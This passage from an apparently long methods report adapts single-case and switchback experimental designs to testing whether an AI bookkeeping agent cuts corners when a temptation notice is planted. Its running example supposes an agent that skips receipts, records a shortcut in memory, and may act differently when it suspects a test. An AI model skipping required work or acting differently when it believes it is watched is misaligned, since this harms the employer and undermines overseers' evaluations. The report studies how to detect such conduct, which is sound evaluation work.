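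Basse and colleagues split the total effect in two by adding a third schedule, in which the subject gets the treatment on day t and no earlier day. The *instantaneous effect* is the difference between this single exposure and no exposure. The *habituation effect* is the difference between constant exposure and the single exposure. Both of those schedules include the treatment on day t, so only the earlier days can account for this difference.

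Here are two invented agents on day 40:

| | Agent that gets bored | Agent that takes notes |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the notice | 4% | 4% |
| Sees it on day 40 only | 22% | 22% |
| Sees it every day | 12% | 35% |
| Instantaneous effect | +18 points | +18 points |
| Habituation effect | −10 points | +13 points |
| Total effect | +8 points | +31 points |

The first column shows the pattern that gave the habituation effect its name. Basse and colleagues describe an American experiment in which households received monthly reports on their energy use. The first report reduced consumption, but the effect shrank dramatically after a few more. People who keep seeing poor advertisements likewise learn to ignore them. The second column is at least as plausible for an agent that records what worked. It also counts as habituation, because the definition covers any cumulative effect of earlier exposures,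 in either direction. A safety test that exposed each agent to the notice only once would give both agents the same score.

Basse and colleagues estimate the two parts by randomly assigning many subjects to constant treatment, no treatment or a single exposure. One agent run can follow only one of these schedules, so an assumption has to replace the comparison between subjects.

Liang and Recht (2023), in *Randomization Inference When N Equals One*, assume that the effects simply add up:

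Y_t = e_t + g_0·w_t + g_1·w_(t−1) + g_2·w_(t−2) + …

Here e_t is what the agent would have done with no notices, and it can drift in any way as long as the coin tosses don't influence it. The number g_0 is the effect of today's notice, g_1 the effect of yesterday's, and so on. Each of these numbers must stay the same throughout the run, and they must shrink reasonably fast as the notices get older. Their sum is the effect that showing the notice every day would have late in a long run, even though the agent never saw it every day.

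Liang and Recht use a small example to show what this adds to a comparison of whole phases. One painkiller gives one unit of relief on the day the patient takes it and one more the next day. Another gives none on the first day and two units on the second. After two days on either drug, the patient has two units of relief, so a trial that measures only at the end of each two-day period can't distinguish them, although most patients would prefer the one that works sooner. Similarly, one agent might cut corners as soon as it reads the notice, while another writes itself a reminder and starts cutting corners the next morning.

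This approach can give imprecise estimates even when its assumptions are true. Liang and Recht simulated a 35-day trial that switched at random between two drugs every day, with each drug's effect halving daily. Their estimates of the two-day cumulative effect averaged 1.516, close to the true value of 1.5, but the standard deviation across simulated trials was larger than the effect itself.

The bored agent in the table doesn't fit the additive formula. Its earlier exposures take ten points off the effect of today's notice, but the formula would subtract those ten points whether or not the notice is up today. If the experimenter posted the notice for 39 days and took it down on day 40, the formula would give a skip rate of 4 − 10 = −6% of the receipts, which is impossible. An agent that has learned to ignore a notice behaves differently only while the notice is up, and a sum of separate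 daily effects can't represent that. Liang and Recht leave responses of this kind to future work.

The experimenter can instead use long phases. If the carryover horizon is nine days, an agent at the end of a ten-day temptation phase behaves as though the notice had always been there. But the ABAB record then has only four usable days, the last of each phase, and the experimenter has to assume that days 10, 20, 30 and 40 are otherwise alike. Assigning the notice by a daily coin toss would not help, because any given ten-day stretch has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having the notice every day.

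### What the coin secures

Carryover remains under a random schedule. If the agent made a note on day 12, the note is still there on day 13 whichever way the coin falls. But the toss doesn't depend on the note, so days with a notice don't systematically have more of this history behind them than days without one. Bojinov and Shephard can therefore estimate the average effect of today's notice without limiting carryover or assuming that the agent's behaviour is stable. Month-end rushes and a slow decline in care add noise to the estimate but don't bias it.

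They can also run an exact test of the hypothesis that the notice has no effect on any day under any schedule. This hypothesis is the basis of the randomisation tests used for reversal designs. Rejecting it means that the notice had some effect at some point, but doesn't show the size or direction of that effect.

These results require that each experimental condition had some chance of being used on every day, and that the experimenter knows what that chance was. The chance may depend on what the agent has done so far. Many behavioural experiments don't meet this requirement. Neither a fixed ABAB schedule nor switching when the data settle, as Sidman's followers do, assigns conditions at random. A researcher could still watch the graph and meet the requirement by flipping a coin to decide whether to switch that day or wait.

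Without a coin, stability has to do the work. Piccininni and colleagues define their target, the *U-CATE*, as the expected outcome under constant treatment minus the expected outcome under none, for an individual with a particular set of starting characteristics, U:

U-CATE_t(u) = E[Y_t(1, …, 1) | U = u] − E[Y_t(0, …, 0) | U = u].

U covers everything present at the start that keeps affecting the outcome. For an agent, it would include the model version, the instructions and the initial files. If nothing carries over, and the same rule produces the outcome every day, the difference between the average outcome on notice days and on other days is an unbiased estimate of the U-CATE. The schedule does not have to be random, and the acne participants followed a fixed one.

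An experimenter can partly check the stability assumption. If it holds, the agent's baseline days should resemble each other throughout the run, and so should its notice days. Piccininni and colleagues found no significant drift in the acne scores, but with 24 measurements per condition, they could have missed a moderate trend.

Four analyses of the acne data, each under different assumptions, all favoured the gel for the second participant. If there was no carryover, the difference of −0.094 estimates how much the gel helped. If the gel's effects could last indefinitely, the same figure can only be used to test whether the gel did anything at all. The size of the effect therefore depends on assumptions that can't be checked from the graph.

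Neither approach shows why the notice had its effect. If the agent takes the notice for a test and behaves differently for that reason, it will do so only on notice days, and the estimated effect will include the effect of its suspicion. Choosing those days by coin toss doesn't prevent this, because the toss controls only when the notice appears.

### When the agent's own choices are random

A language model's output usually depends partly on chance, so with the same history and the same notice, the agent might skip two receipts one day and four if that day were repeated. If it handles 50 invoices a day and has a 4% chance of skipping each receipt, it will skip two a day on average, but on about one day in eight it will skip none.

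There are two ways to handle the agent's randomness. Bojinov and Shephard treat every potential outcome as a fixed number, so only the schedule is random. The question is then what this run would have done on another schedule with the same random draws. That is a natural question about a particular incident, although it is not obvious what "the same draws" means once the agent is reading a different text. Piccininni and colleagues instead treat chance as noise and average over it, so the claim is about the agent's *probability* of skipping a receipt. This claim is usually more useful, because it rarely matters much whether chance produced two skipped receipts or three on day 15.

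A long run averages out luck that affects only a single day, but it may not average out luck whose effects persist in a memory store. Suppose an agent has a 50% probability of writing down a shortcut in the first week. The notice raises its share of skipped receipts for the rest of the run by 30 percentage points if it wrote the shortcut down, and by six if it didn't. The average effect over all the runs that could begin from this starting point is 18 points, but no single run will show that effect, however long it lasts. The three Grok 4 runs that diverged even at temperature zero suggest that this is a practical concern.

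A claim about a run therefore doesn't automatically extend to the same model with the same instructions and files on day 1, let alone to the model in general. This limit hardly matters with patients, since no two people share all their characteristics, and Piccininni and colleagues concede that their population of identical individuals is usually imaginary. But an experimenter can create that population for an agent by starting many copies from the same saved state.

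### When the model changes during the run

A provider may update the model halfway through the 40 days. The context, files and memory carry over, so it is still the same run by the definition used here. But the update changes the rule that determines how the agent responds to a notice, and Piccininni and colleagues assume that this rule stays the same.

They do allow for some kinds of change. If a patient's back pain depends on the day of the week, alternating whole weeks of treatment ensures that each weekday occurs equally often with and without it. An experimenter can balance Mondays and Fridays for the bookkeeping agent in the same way. An update is harder to balance because it happens only once.

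In the ABAB schedule, the worst day for a model update is day 21. The old model would run for the first baseline and temptation phases, and the new model for the second. This would make two AB experiments on different models instead of one ABAB experiment, and the fall in skipped receipts on day 21 might be due to the update or to the removal of the notice.

Daily coin tosses are less vulnerable to a model update. Suppose the notice raises the share by 26 points under the old model and by ten under the new one. Bojinov and Shephard's estimator remains unbiased for the average effect over the run, which is 18 points, but that is not the effect under either model. If the experimenter knows the date of the update, they can estimate the effect separately for each version, though each estimate rests on 20 days instead of 40. If the provider made the change silently, the experimenter may never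 learn that there were two effects to estimate. The simplest protection is to fix the model version for the whole run where the provider allows it, and otherwise to log the version with every action.

The same problem returns after day 40. An estimate from a finished trial applies to the patient's future only if the process that produced it continues unchanged (Piccininni et al.). That may hold for years in a patient with a stable chronic illness, but it stops holding for the bookkeeping agent as soon as the provider replaces the model.

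## Calculation and simulation: how reliable reversal designs are

Choosing the schedule at random makes it legitimate to draw a causal conclusion from one run, but 40 days may not be enough to reach one. That depends on how many other schedules could have been drawn, and on how clearly the result for the actual schedule differs from the results calculated for the others.

### A randomisation test, step by step

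In the AB version of the bookkeeping experiment, which is the easiest to follow, the notice goes up once and stays up. The experimenter decides beforehand that each phase must last at least five days, so the notice can go up on any of 31 days, from day 6 to day 36. The experimenter draws one of these days at random and gets day 21. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent skips exactly 4% of receipts on each of the first 20 days and 22% on each of the last 20.

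The test starts by assuming that the notice has no effect at all. If so, the agent would have produced the same 40 daily figures whichever start day had been drawn, and only the labelling of days as "baseline" or "temptation" would have changed. The experimenter can therefore split the same figures at each of the 31 possible start days and calculate the difference between the two averages each time.

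| Start day | Average before | Average from that day on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0% | 14.3% | 10.3 points |
| 20 | 4.0% | 21.1% | 17.1 points |
| **21 (actual)** | 4.0% | 22.0% | **18.0 points** |
| 22 | 4.9% | 22.0% | 17.1 points |
| 36 | 11.7% | 22.0% | 10.3 points |

The actual start day gives the largest difference of all 31. If the notice had no effect, the draw would have picked that day one time in 31, so the p-value is 1/31, or 0.032. No AB record with these rules can give a lower p-value. *Randomized single-case AB phase designs* (Michiels and Onghena, 2018) works through a similar example with 26 measurements and at least three in each phase. The actual start point again gives the largest difference, this time out of 21 possible start points, so the p-value is 0.048.

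Randomising the start day partly answers the complaint that an AB design is only quasi-experimental. The company closes its books on the same date whichever start day is drawn, and the p-value already accounts for the chance that the draw makes such an event look like an effect of the notice. Michiels and Onghena therefore count the randomised AB design as a valid experiment, especially for treatments that nobody can withdraw, though they agree that more phases give better protection. Randomising doesn't help with anything that always accompanies the notice. For example, if the experimenter has to restart the agent to post the notice, the restart always happens on the start day too.

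An ABAB design has three changes to place instead of one. Once each of the four phases has its minimum of five days, the remaining 20 days can be divided among them in 1,771 ways. If the draw gave the schedule in the original example, with daily figures of 4%, 22%, 6% and 24% in the four phases, the difference would again be 18 points. No other schedule would give more than 17.2 points, so the p-value would be 1/1,771, or about 0.0006.

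### Why a small attainable p-value doesn't guarantee power

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real effect. A small change to the example that gave 1/31 shows that the AB design can miss a large effect. Suppose the agent reacts to the notice one day late, so that it still skips 4% of receipts on day 21 and only goes up to 22% on day 22. The difference for the actual start day drops to 17.1 points, while day 22 gives 18.0 and day 23 gives 17.2. The actual day therefore ranks third, and the p-value is 3/31, or 0.097. This is above the usual 5% threshold, even though the notice more than quintupled the share of skipped receipts and the record had no noise.

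Schedules with neighbouring start days are nearly identical. Starting on day 22 instead of day 21 changes the label of only one day out of 40. This makes the 5% threshold hard to reach, because the actual schedule must rank first among the 31, ahead of those that differ from it by only a day or two. Ranking second gives a p-value of 2/31, or 0.065. The run would have to last 49 days for second place to meet the threshold.

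The same delay affects the ABAB design less. If the agent reacts a day late to both notices, 21 of the 1,771 schedules do at least as well as the actual one, which gives a p-value of 0.012. Many of the 1,771 are also near copies of the actual schedule, but the actual schedule can rank as low as 88th and still give a p-value below 0.05.

An experimenter who expects a delay can allow for it, for example by leaving the first day of each phase out of the averages. Michiels and Onghena cite work showing that such adjustments increase power when effects are delayed or gradual. But the experimenter has to choose the adjustment before seeing the data, because trying several and keeping the one with the lowest p-value can raise the false-positive rate above 5%.

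### Drift, and what simulations say about it

An agent's behaviour may also drift for reasons unrelated to the notice. Suppose its share of skipped receipts rises by half a point a day throughout the run. The average after the dividing line is exactly 10 points higher than the average before it, wherever the line falls, so all 31 start days tie and the p-value is 1.

Ordinary statistical tests don't have this protection. Michiels and Onghena take a record that counts from 1 to 10, with the first five values in phase A and the last five in phase B. The treatment did nothing, but a standard t-test, which ignores the order of the measurements, gives a p-value of 0.0011, while the randomisation test gives 1.

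They then ran simulations to see how drift affects power. They combined different run lengths, effects, trends and degrees of dependence between successive measurements into 3,750 conditions, and generated 1,000 records for each. When the treatment had no effect, the test's false alarm rate stayed within 5%, as the test's construction guarantees.

Power was much less satisfactory. Michiels and Onghena measured effects in standard deviations of the noise and, based on published single-case studies, treated 1 as small and 4 as large. No condition with 30 measurements reached 80% power, and neither did any condition with a small effect, even with 120 measurements. Increasing the number of measurements from 30 to 60 raised power a lot, but going beyond 60 raised it very little.

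Suppose the bookkeeping agent handles 50 invoices a day and has a 4% chance of skipping each receipt. The share of receipts it skips each day then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points from chance alone, so a large effect is a rise of about 11 points and a small one is a rise of about three. A temptation that raised the skipping rate from 4% to 7% would nearly double the agent's misconduct, but a randomised AB experiment would probably miss it.

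The table gives the average power for a large effect with 60 measurements. "Whole phases" compares the averages of the two phases. "At the switch" compares only the last three baseline measurements with the first three under treatment.

| Trend | Whole phases, effect upward | Whole phases, effect downward | At the switch, effect upward | At the switch, effect downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 87% | 94% | 94% |
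| Small, upward in both phases | 87% | 0% | 95% | 80% |
| Large, upward in both phases | 87% | 0% | 95% | 27% |
| None in baseline, small upward trend under treatment | 42% | 31% | 93% | 93% |
| Small upward trend in baseline, small downward trend under treatment | 19% | 13% | 95% | 82% |

The zeros arise because Michiels and Onghena used the size of the difference between phases and ignored its direction. With a small upward trend and no treatment effect, the second phase is 7.5 standard deviations higher than the first at every possible start point. A treatment that lowers the outcome by 4 standard deviations reduces this difference to 3.5 at the actual start point and reduces it less at every other one, so the actual start point has the smallest difference. An experimenter who predicted the direction would use the signed difference and avoid this problem. Someone who plants a temptation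 usually predicts that misconduct will rise.

The simulated trends were also steep. Even the "small" trend adds a quarter of a standard deviation at every measurement, or about 15 standard deviations over 60 measurements, which is nearly four times the large effect. Milder drift would distort the results less. The comparison at the switch did well partly because the simulated effects were immediate. It would lose much of that advantage if the effect were delayed, for example if an agent first wrote itself a reminder and cut corners the next morning.

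### How often does the first comparison mislead?

Simulated records are only as realistic as the assumptions that generated them. In *Using Single-Case Designs in Practical Settings*, Lanovaz, Turgeon and colleagues (2018) examined 501 real ABAB graphs from theses and dissertations. They checked whether the first A and B phases alone would have led to the same conclusion as the full graph. In about 85% of cases, the later phases replicated the initial effect at least once. Larger initial effects may be more likely to replicate, and Lanovaz and colleagues cautiously suggest that researchers might skip the replication when the initial effect is above some size. They call the idea controversial and want more research before anyone changes their practice.

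Some of the first effects in the other 15% were presumably coincidences, but others may have been real effects that lasted, as with the pupil who keeps studying after the praise stops. The 15% is therefore not a rate of false alarms. "At least once" is also a fairly lenient standard, because professional guidelines call for three demonstrations of an effect.

The 85% doesn't apply to planted temptations either, because people who write dissertations mostly test treatments they expect to work. Imagine 100 AB experiments with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If 80 of the treatments really work, there will be 64 true positives and one false positive. If only 20 of 100 temptations affect the agent, there will be 16 true positives and four false positives, so a fifth of the apparent effects will be spurious. Nobody knows what share of planted temptations change an agent's behaviour, and until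 someone does, the second A and B phases are worth running.

### Testing the total effect when the past matters

All the tests so far use the hypothesis that the notice makes no difference on any day under any schedule. A company considering making its ranking scheme permanent cares only about the total effect, the difference between always showing the notice and never showing it. An agent might get careless for two days whenever its queue changes, whether the notice is going up or coming down, and then go back to 4%. A permanent scheme would do almost no harm in that case. But because the notice has some effect under some schedules, the ordinary test could correctly reject its hypothesis, and a hasty reader would take the rejection as evidence against the scheme.

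Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, offer a test for the total effect. A switchback experiment is the technology industry's version of a reversal design. For example, a ride-hailing company can't easily test a new fare on half the passengers in a city, because both halves compete for the same drivers. Instead, it randomly assigns the whole city to the new or old fare for each block of time. The city is a single subject, like the agent, and the fare in one block may still affect where drivers are when the next block begins.

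For this test, the experimenter chooses a carryover horizon of m days before the run and divides the run into sections longer than m days, each made up of one or more coin-toss blocks. After the run, they keep only the sections in which the condition never changed and drop the first m days of each, so that nothing from before the section can affect the remaining days. They then compare the actual result with the results they would get by reassigning whole sections to "notice" or "no notice" while leaving the rest of the schedule unchanged.

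The reassignment is valid because every remaining day has a recent history either entirely with the notice or entirely without it. If there is no total effect, the agent would have behaved the same way on any such day with the opposite history. The hypothesis doesn't cover days with mixed histories, so the test leaves them out.

With m = 2 and ten four-day blocks, each block can serve as a section. The experimenter drops the first two days of each, which leaves 20 usable days and 2^10 = 1,024 ways to reassign the sections. With twenty two-day blocks, dropping two days from each would leave nothing, so the experimenter has to pair the blocks in advance and keeps only the pairs whose two tosses agree. That happens half the time, so on average five of the ten pairs remain. Five pairs give ten usable days and 2^5 = 32 reassignments.

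Doubling the number of coin tosses therefore makes the test much weaker. With fair coins, the lowest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of reassignments, so at least five sections must survive for a result to be significant at the 5% level. With 20 two-day blocks, fewer than five survive in 38% of experiments, and the test can't detect an effect of any size in those experiments.

| Schedule for 40 days, m = 2 | Sections that survive, on average | Usable days, on average | Chance that at least five survive |
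|---|---|---|---|
| Ten four-day blocks | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| Twenty two-day blocks, paired | 5 | 10 | 62% |
| A toss every morning, grouped in threes | about 3 | about 3 | 21% |

The daily toss in the last row was the best schedule for estimating how much today's notice adds for an agent with a mixed history, but it is nearly useless for estimating the effect of a permanent notice.

The experimenter must also choose carefully how to measure the difference. One statistic that Liu and Zhong suggest amounts, with fair coins, to adding up the averages of the notice sections, subtracting those of the others, and scaling the result. Suppose skip rates averaged 22% in each of the five four-day sections with the notice and 4% in each of the five without it. Relabelling a 4% section as a notice section increases the total, because its average is positive. All 32 ways of relabelling the 4% sections,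 including leaving them all unchanged, therefore give a total at least as large as the actual schedule's. The p-value is 32/1,024, or 0.031, even though the data contain no noise. If the experimenter first subtracts the overall average of 13% from every section, the 4% sections become negative, the actual schedule has the largest total, and the p-value is 1/1,024. Liu and Zhong warn that a high average level or strong seasonal variation can reduce power in this way, and recommend removing predictable variation first.

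Long carryover is harder to handle because every section must be longer than the carryover horizon. If the horizon is m days, five sections need at least 5 × (m + 1) days in total. A nine-day horizon would therefore require 50 days, more than the 40-day run allows. Even with 50 days, each section would contribute only one usable day, and the actual schedule would have to rank first out of 32.

Liu and Zhong find the same problem in much larger experiments. They simulated a fleet of 300 vehicles answering 300,000 requests, with a coin toss setting the fare for each block of 1,000 requests. If they allowed for carryover lasting 5,000 requests, a section was usable only if it had six blocks in a row with the same fare. The expected number of usable sections was only 1.6 out of 50, with a 98% chance of fewer than five. In 227 of 1,000 simulated experiments, no usable data remained.

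In Liu and Zhong's simulations, the test kept its false-alarm rate close to 5%, even when the noise included occasional enormous values. The ordinary randomisation test sometimes rejected too often in the same situations, because it was testing the stronger hypothesis. Their main simulations had at least 28 blocks, so they provide little evidence about power in a run with ten. Another version of their test covers the *average* total effect, where a rise on some days can cancel a fall on others, but its guarantee holds only as the number of blocks becomes large.

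### Checking for carryover and anticipation

Everything in the last section of this report depends on choosing a long enough horizon, and Liu and Zhong also provide a way to check the choice. The experimenter checks whether the agent skipped more receipts late in an even-numbered section of the experiment when the notice was up in the section before. With ten four-day sections and a horizon of two days (m = 2), the first comparison uses days 7 and 8. If carryover lasts no more than two days, behaviour on those days can depend on the notice from day 5 onwards, but not on days 1 to 4. The experimenter then re-tosses the coins for the odd-numbered sections to see how often chance would produce an association as strong.

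The experimenter starts with the shortest plausible horizon, moves to a longer one each time the test rejects, and stops at the first horizon it doesn't reject. The chance that any rejected horizon was actually long enough is at most 5%. But the horizon where the sequence stops may also be too short, because the test may have lacked the power to reject it. Ten sections make only five pairs and 32 possible assignments, so the test can reject at the 5% level only if the actual assignment gives a more extreme result than the other 31.

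In their simulations, power was highest when the extra carryover began just beyond the proposed horizon and lower when it appeared only after a longer delay. If the agent has a memory, the test can miss permanent carryover altogether. Suppose the agent sees the notice on day 1, writes down the shortcut, and follows that note for the rest of the run. Every later section then has the same raised level, regardless of the toss before it, so there is no association to detect.

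Liu and Zhong advise fixing the horizon for the total-effect test in advance, rather than letting this procedure choose it. When they let the procedure choose it in simulations where the new price was identical to the old one, false alarms stayed between 4% and 6%, but they have no proof that this will hold in general.

Their test for anticipation looks for an effect in the opposite direction, from a coming notice to the agent's earlier behaviour. If there is one, behaviour just before a toss takes effect should be associated with how that toss turns out. The experimenter holds the early part of the schedule fixed, redraws the rest, and compares the actual schedule with each alternative using only the days before the two differ. Without anticipation, the agent's behaviour on those days would be the same under both schedules. The comparison depends mostly on whether, on the last of those days,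 the agent was above or below its average up to then.

This test would be useful if the agent might have found the folder of dated notices. With fair coins and a one-sided prediction, the agent's behaviour must fit the next toss at each of the first five redrawn blocks for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Tossing the coin only when each block begins is easier and prevents the leak.

### The optimal times to switch

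*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) shows how to choose the length of the blocks. The experimenter chooses the days on which to toss a coin to assign the treatment, and the probability of heads. The best design is the one that makes the estimate of the total effect as precise as possible under worst-case outcomes. Short blocks allow more coin tosses, which improves precision, but they break up the stretches of constant treatment needed to estimate the total effect.

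For a horizon of two periods, the solution is to toss a fair coin for each block and make the blocks two periods long, with longer ones at the beginning and end. Over 40 days, this takes 18 tosses, with a four-day block at each end and sixteen two-day blocks between them.

This schedule is optimal for estimating the average total effect, but not necessarily for Liu and Zhong's test. If the experimenter pairs the sixteen short blocks and treats each long block as a section, an average of four of the eight pairs will remain, giving an average of six sections. The chance of having at least five sections is 86%, compared with 62% for equal two-day blocks and 100% for ten four-day blocks. An experimenter should therefore choose the analysis before the schedule.

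Bojinov and colleagues report that their methods remain valid if the assumed horizon is wrong, though they become slightly less precise. Liu and Zhong's test for the total effect does not remain valid if the horizon is too short. Even a valid estimate with too short a horizon measures only the effect of that many consecutive days with the notice, which may be much smaller than the effect of a permanent notice.

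Both papers rely on what companies know about their markets. Bojinov and colleagues mention that the effect of surge pricing typically fades within an hour or two, and they consider anticipation impossible by design because passengers don't know the next hour's price. Experimenters have no comparable rule of thumb for how long an offer of a high ranking stays in an agent's notes.

### The graph and the coin

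Behaviour analysts who, like Sidman, switch conditions only when the record is steady, and who judge the result by eye, would object to this whole approach. Under a preset schedule, the notice may go up during a climb or a slump, when the baseline gives no basis for predicting what would have happened without it. These analysts can add that anyone can see on the graph whether Robbie was studying, whereas a p-value measures neither the size of the change nor its practical importance.

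Behaviour analysts also have good reason to distrust standard statistics. Levin (2026), in *Single-Case Intervention Research in the Health Sciences*, explains that measurements from one subject depend on each other, so t-tests and similar methods produce too many false positives. Jacobs (2019), in an abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club, concedes that p-values have a bad record but argues that those from randomisation tests are different and fit the tradition of studying individuals.

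Statisticians object mainly to letting the data decide when to switch phases. Suppose the notice has no effect, and the agent's daily share of misconduct is either 2% or 6% with equal probability. To get a clean baseline, the experimenter posts the notice after three 2% days in a row. The next three days should average about 4%, so misconduct will seem to have doubled when the notice went up. The same illusion arises when an experimenter waits for a calm spell before planting a temptation, or for a slump before helping an agent. Levin recommends choosing the start point at random so that the researcher doesn't decide when to switch.

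*A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions* points out that researchers who judge graphs by eye, without objective rules, can be biased or reach inconsistent conclusions. Michiels and Onghena cite studies in which judges often disagreed about the same graph, and note that small but systematic effects are hard to see. They also point out that visual analysis has no built-in protection against false alarms. A randomisation test has a known maximum false-alarm rate, but even an experienced analyst judging by eye can't say how often a convincing graph is a false alarm.

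Some analysts use simple rules to make their judgements more consistent. In the dual-criteria method, they extend two lines from the baseline into the treatment phase and count how many points fall beyond both. Falligant and colleagues (2020) tested the method on real clinical data. According to a summary for practitioners, Behaviorist Book Club's *Using dual‐criteria methods to supplement visual inspection*, the method is safe only when the treatment phase is long and the baseline is steady. Steady baselines matter, as behaviour analysts have always held, but a rule for reading the graph can mislead when the phases are short.

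Supporters of visual analysis and supporters of statistical analysis are closer in practice than this suggests. Michiels and Onghena note a general consensus that researchers should use both together. *A tutorial for software options to aid in assessing functional relations* (Manolov, 2026) reviews free websites that combine graphs and visual aids with numerical measures.

Masked visual analysis turns visual inspection into a randomisation test by dividing the work between an analyst and a colleague. For the bookkeeping agent, the run would open with a baseline that both know about. The analyst would then track the daily share of skipped receipts without knowing whether the notice is up. When the record looks steady, the analyst asks for the next phase, and the colleague secretly tosses a coin to decide whether the notice will be up. After eight such phases, the analyst writes down a guess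 about whether the notice was up in each one, and the colleague then reveals the tosses.

Eight tosses have 256 possible outcomes. If the notice has no effect, the record contains no information about the tosses, and the analyst has a 1/256 chance of guessing all eight correctly. Allowing one mistake raises this to 9/256, or 3.5%, still below 5%. The analyst can wait as long as necessary in each phase without changing these probabilities, because if the notice has no effect, a decision based on the record can't depend on the tosses. Waiting also gives any temporary effects of the previous phase time to fade, and nobody has to set the waiting time in advance. However, this makes the length of the run unpredictable. If each phase needs five days to settle, eight phases take up all 40 days, leaving no time for the opening baseline.

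Masking the analyst is easier with an agent than with a patient, because the software can pass on a single number each day and withhold everything else. It should especially withhold the number of invoices closed, because an analyst who saw, say, 75 on notice days and 50 on ordinary days could guess every phase correctly even if the agent never skipped a receipt.

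## Staggered starts and irreversible actions

If the bookkeeping agent has sent money the bank won't return, removing the notice doesn't recover it. A multiple-baseline design is useful in such cases because it never requires removing the notice.

In the three-account version of the bookkeeping experiment, the notice starts on day 11 for the Ash account, day 21 for Birch and day 31 for Cedar. Instead of accounts, the tiers could be recurring tasks, such as invoices and expense claims, or sub-agents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts and directs.

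### What the two comparisons can detect

If the notice works and nothing spreads between accounts, each account's share of skipped receipts rises from 4% to 22% on its own start day. The within-tier comparison is between an account's days before and after its start. The across-tier comparison is between that account and those that haven't reached their start day, which should stay at 4%.

Slocum and colleagues argue that the waiting accounts are a weaker control than they seem. They can expose an outside event only if it reaches several tiers and has a similar effect in each. One agent handles all three accounts, so a model update on day 11 would reach them all, and Birch and Cedar would probably change along with Ash. But if Ash's supplier switched that day to receipts that take much longer to open, the agent might skip more of them for that reason alone. Birch and Cedar would stay at 4%,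 and the rise in Ash would look like an effect of the notice.

An event can also reach every tier but change behaviour in only one. Slocum and colleagues give the example of worse bullying on the morning school bus, which might disturb a pupil for the first hour and hardly matter later, so only behaviour measured early in the day would change. An agent that always handles Ash first and Cedar last has a similar problem, because its context window is fullest when it reaches Cedar. The experimenter can prevent this by shuffling the order of the accounts each day.

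A change in a waiting account is therefore a clear warning, but a lack of change is only weakly reassuring. Slocum and colleagues rely mainly on replication within tiers.

Replication needs start dates far enough apart, which is easy to get wrong with software. Slocum and colleagues note that most published studies report the gap between tiers in sessions. If a clinic holds up to three sessions a day, a gap of three sessions can put two starts on the same date. An agent may approve 50 invoices in an hour, so an experimenter who posts the notice in Ash after 100 invoices and in Birch after 150 could start both on the same afternoon. Any event that afternoon could then explain both changes.

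### Drawing the order at random

The experimenter can randomly choose the order in which the accounts get the notice and then apply a randomisation test. With three accounts, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. If the notice has no effect, the chosen order has a 1 in 6 chance of being the one that fits the data best.

| Tiers | Possible orders | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 |
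| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 |

Revusky (1967) proposed this approach for treatments after which the baseline can't be recovered. Researchers treat one subject at a time in random order, and at each step they give the remaining untreated subjects a control treatment. Four subjects are enough for a one-tailed result at the 5% level. Comparing two separate groups with a standard rank test requires at least six subjects, which can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, making the smallest possible one-tailed p-value 1/20, or 5%.

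Behaviour analysts accept three tiers when the conditions are good and the results are clear, but three tiers can't produce a significant result if the experimenter randomises only their order. The experimenter can also randomise the start days. *Power of a randomization test* (Bouwmeester and Jongerling, 2020) describes a method in which each place in the order has its own short range of possible start days. If the starts can fall on day 11 or 12, day 21 or 22, and day 31 or 32, there are 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 schedules, and the lowest possible p-value falls to 0.021. Many of these schedules are nearly identical, as in the AB design. The paper cites an earlier simulation study in which the number of schedules had little relation to power.

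Nguyen and Ferron (2014), in *How to Analyze Single-Case Studies in Education*, describe a compromise for researchers who want to use the graph to time the starts. The researchers wait until every baseline is steady, then randomly draw the order in which the tiers start.

Nguyen and Ferron also apply the test to real data from five mothers of autistic children who were learning a technique to encourage speech. Researchers rated how faithfully each mother used the technique. The mothers had random baseline lengths of three to 11 sessions. All five improved, by between 1.40 and 2.51 points, from an average baseline of about 1.65. The average improvement of 1.70 points was only the third-largest result among the 120 possible assignments, so the p-value was 3/120, or 0.025. The ratings kept climbing during treatment, by about 0.08 points a session, and a gradual rise makes the start harder to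 locate. Bouwmeester and Jongerling found in their own simulations that gradual effects, few tiers and strong dependence between successive measurements all reduce power.

In the earlier simulation study they cite, with four participants and two possible start points each, 80% power required an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations. The bookkeeping agent handles 50 invoices a day, which the experimenter has to divide among the four accounts. With 12 or 13 invoices each, an account's daily share has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so the share would have to rise by about eight points. For all 50 invoices together, the standard deviation is about 2.8 points, and a rise of about four would be enough. Adding tiers to a single run therefore increases the number of replications but makes each one noisier.

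### Concurrent and non-concurrent baselines

In a concurrent design, the researcher observes all the tiers over the same period, so the tenth session in one tier takes place between the ninth and eleventh sessions in the others. In a non-concurrent design, the tiers can be months apart. Two articles introduced the non-concurrent design in 1981, partly because clinics seldom see several patients with the same problem at once.

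Most textbooks consider the non-concurrent design weaker. If one patient improves in March and the next patient's baseline begins in June, there is no untreated record from March to show whether something else happened that month. Slocum and colleagues argue that untreated records miss many events anyway, and that patients treated months apart in different cities are very unlikely to share an event that explains both improvements. In their view, the extra distance makes replication stronger. Their article drew five commentaries. In their reply, *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs*, Slocum, Joslyn and colleagues (2022) report that four of the five endorsed non-concurrent designs as strong. They also dispute the fallback position that concurrent designs are at least slightly stronger.

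The argument is convincing for separate patients, but it depends on their being isolated from one another. The accounts in a single agent run aren't isolated, so the concurrent design is the better choice there. Suppose the agent works only on Ash for 13 days, then Birch for 13, then Cedar, and the notice goes up halfway through each period. By the time Birch's baseline begins on day 14, the agent has already worked under the notice for a week and may have made notes about it. In the concurrent version, all three accounts have ten days of baseline before any notice appears. Giving each account to a separate run would restore isolation, but the result would then describe three runs of the same model instead of the one run under investigation.

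### When the notice in one account affects the others

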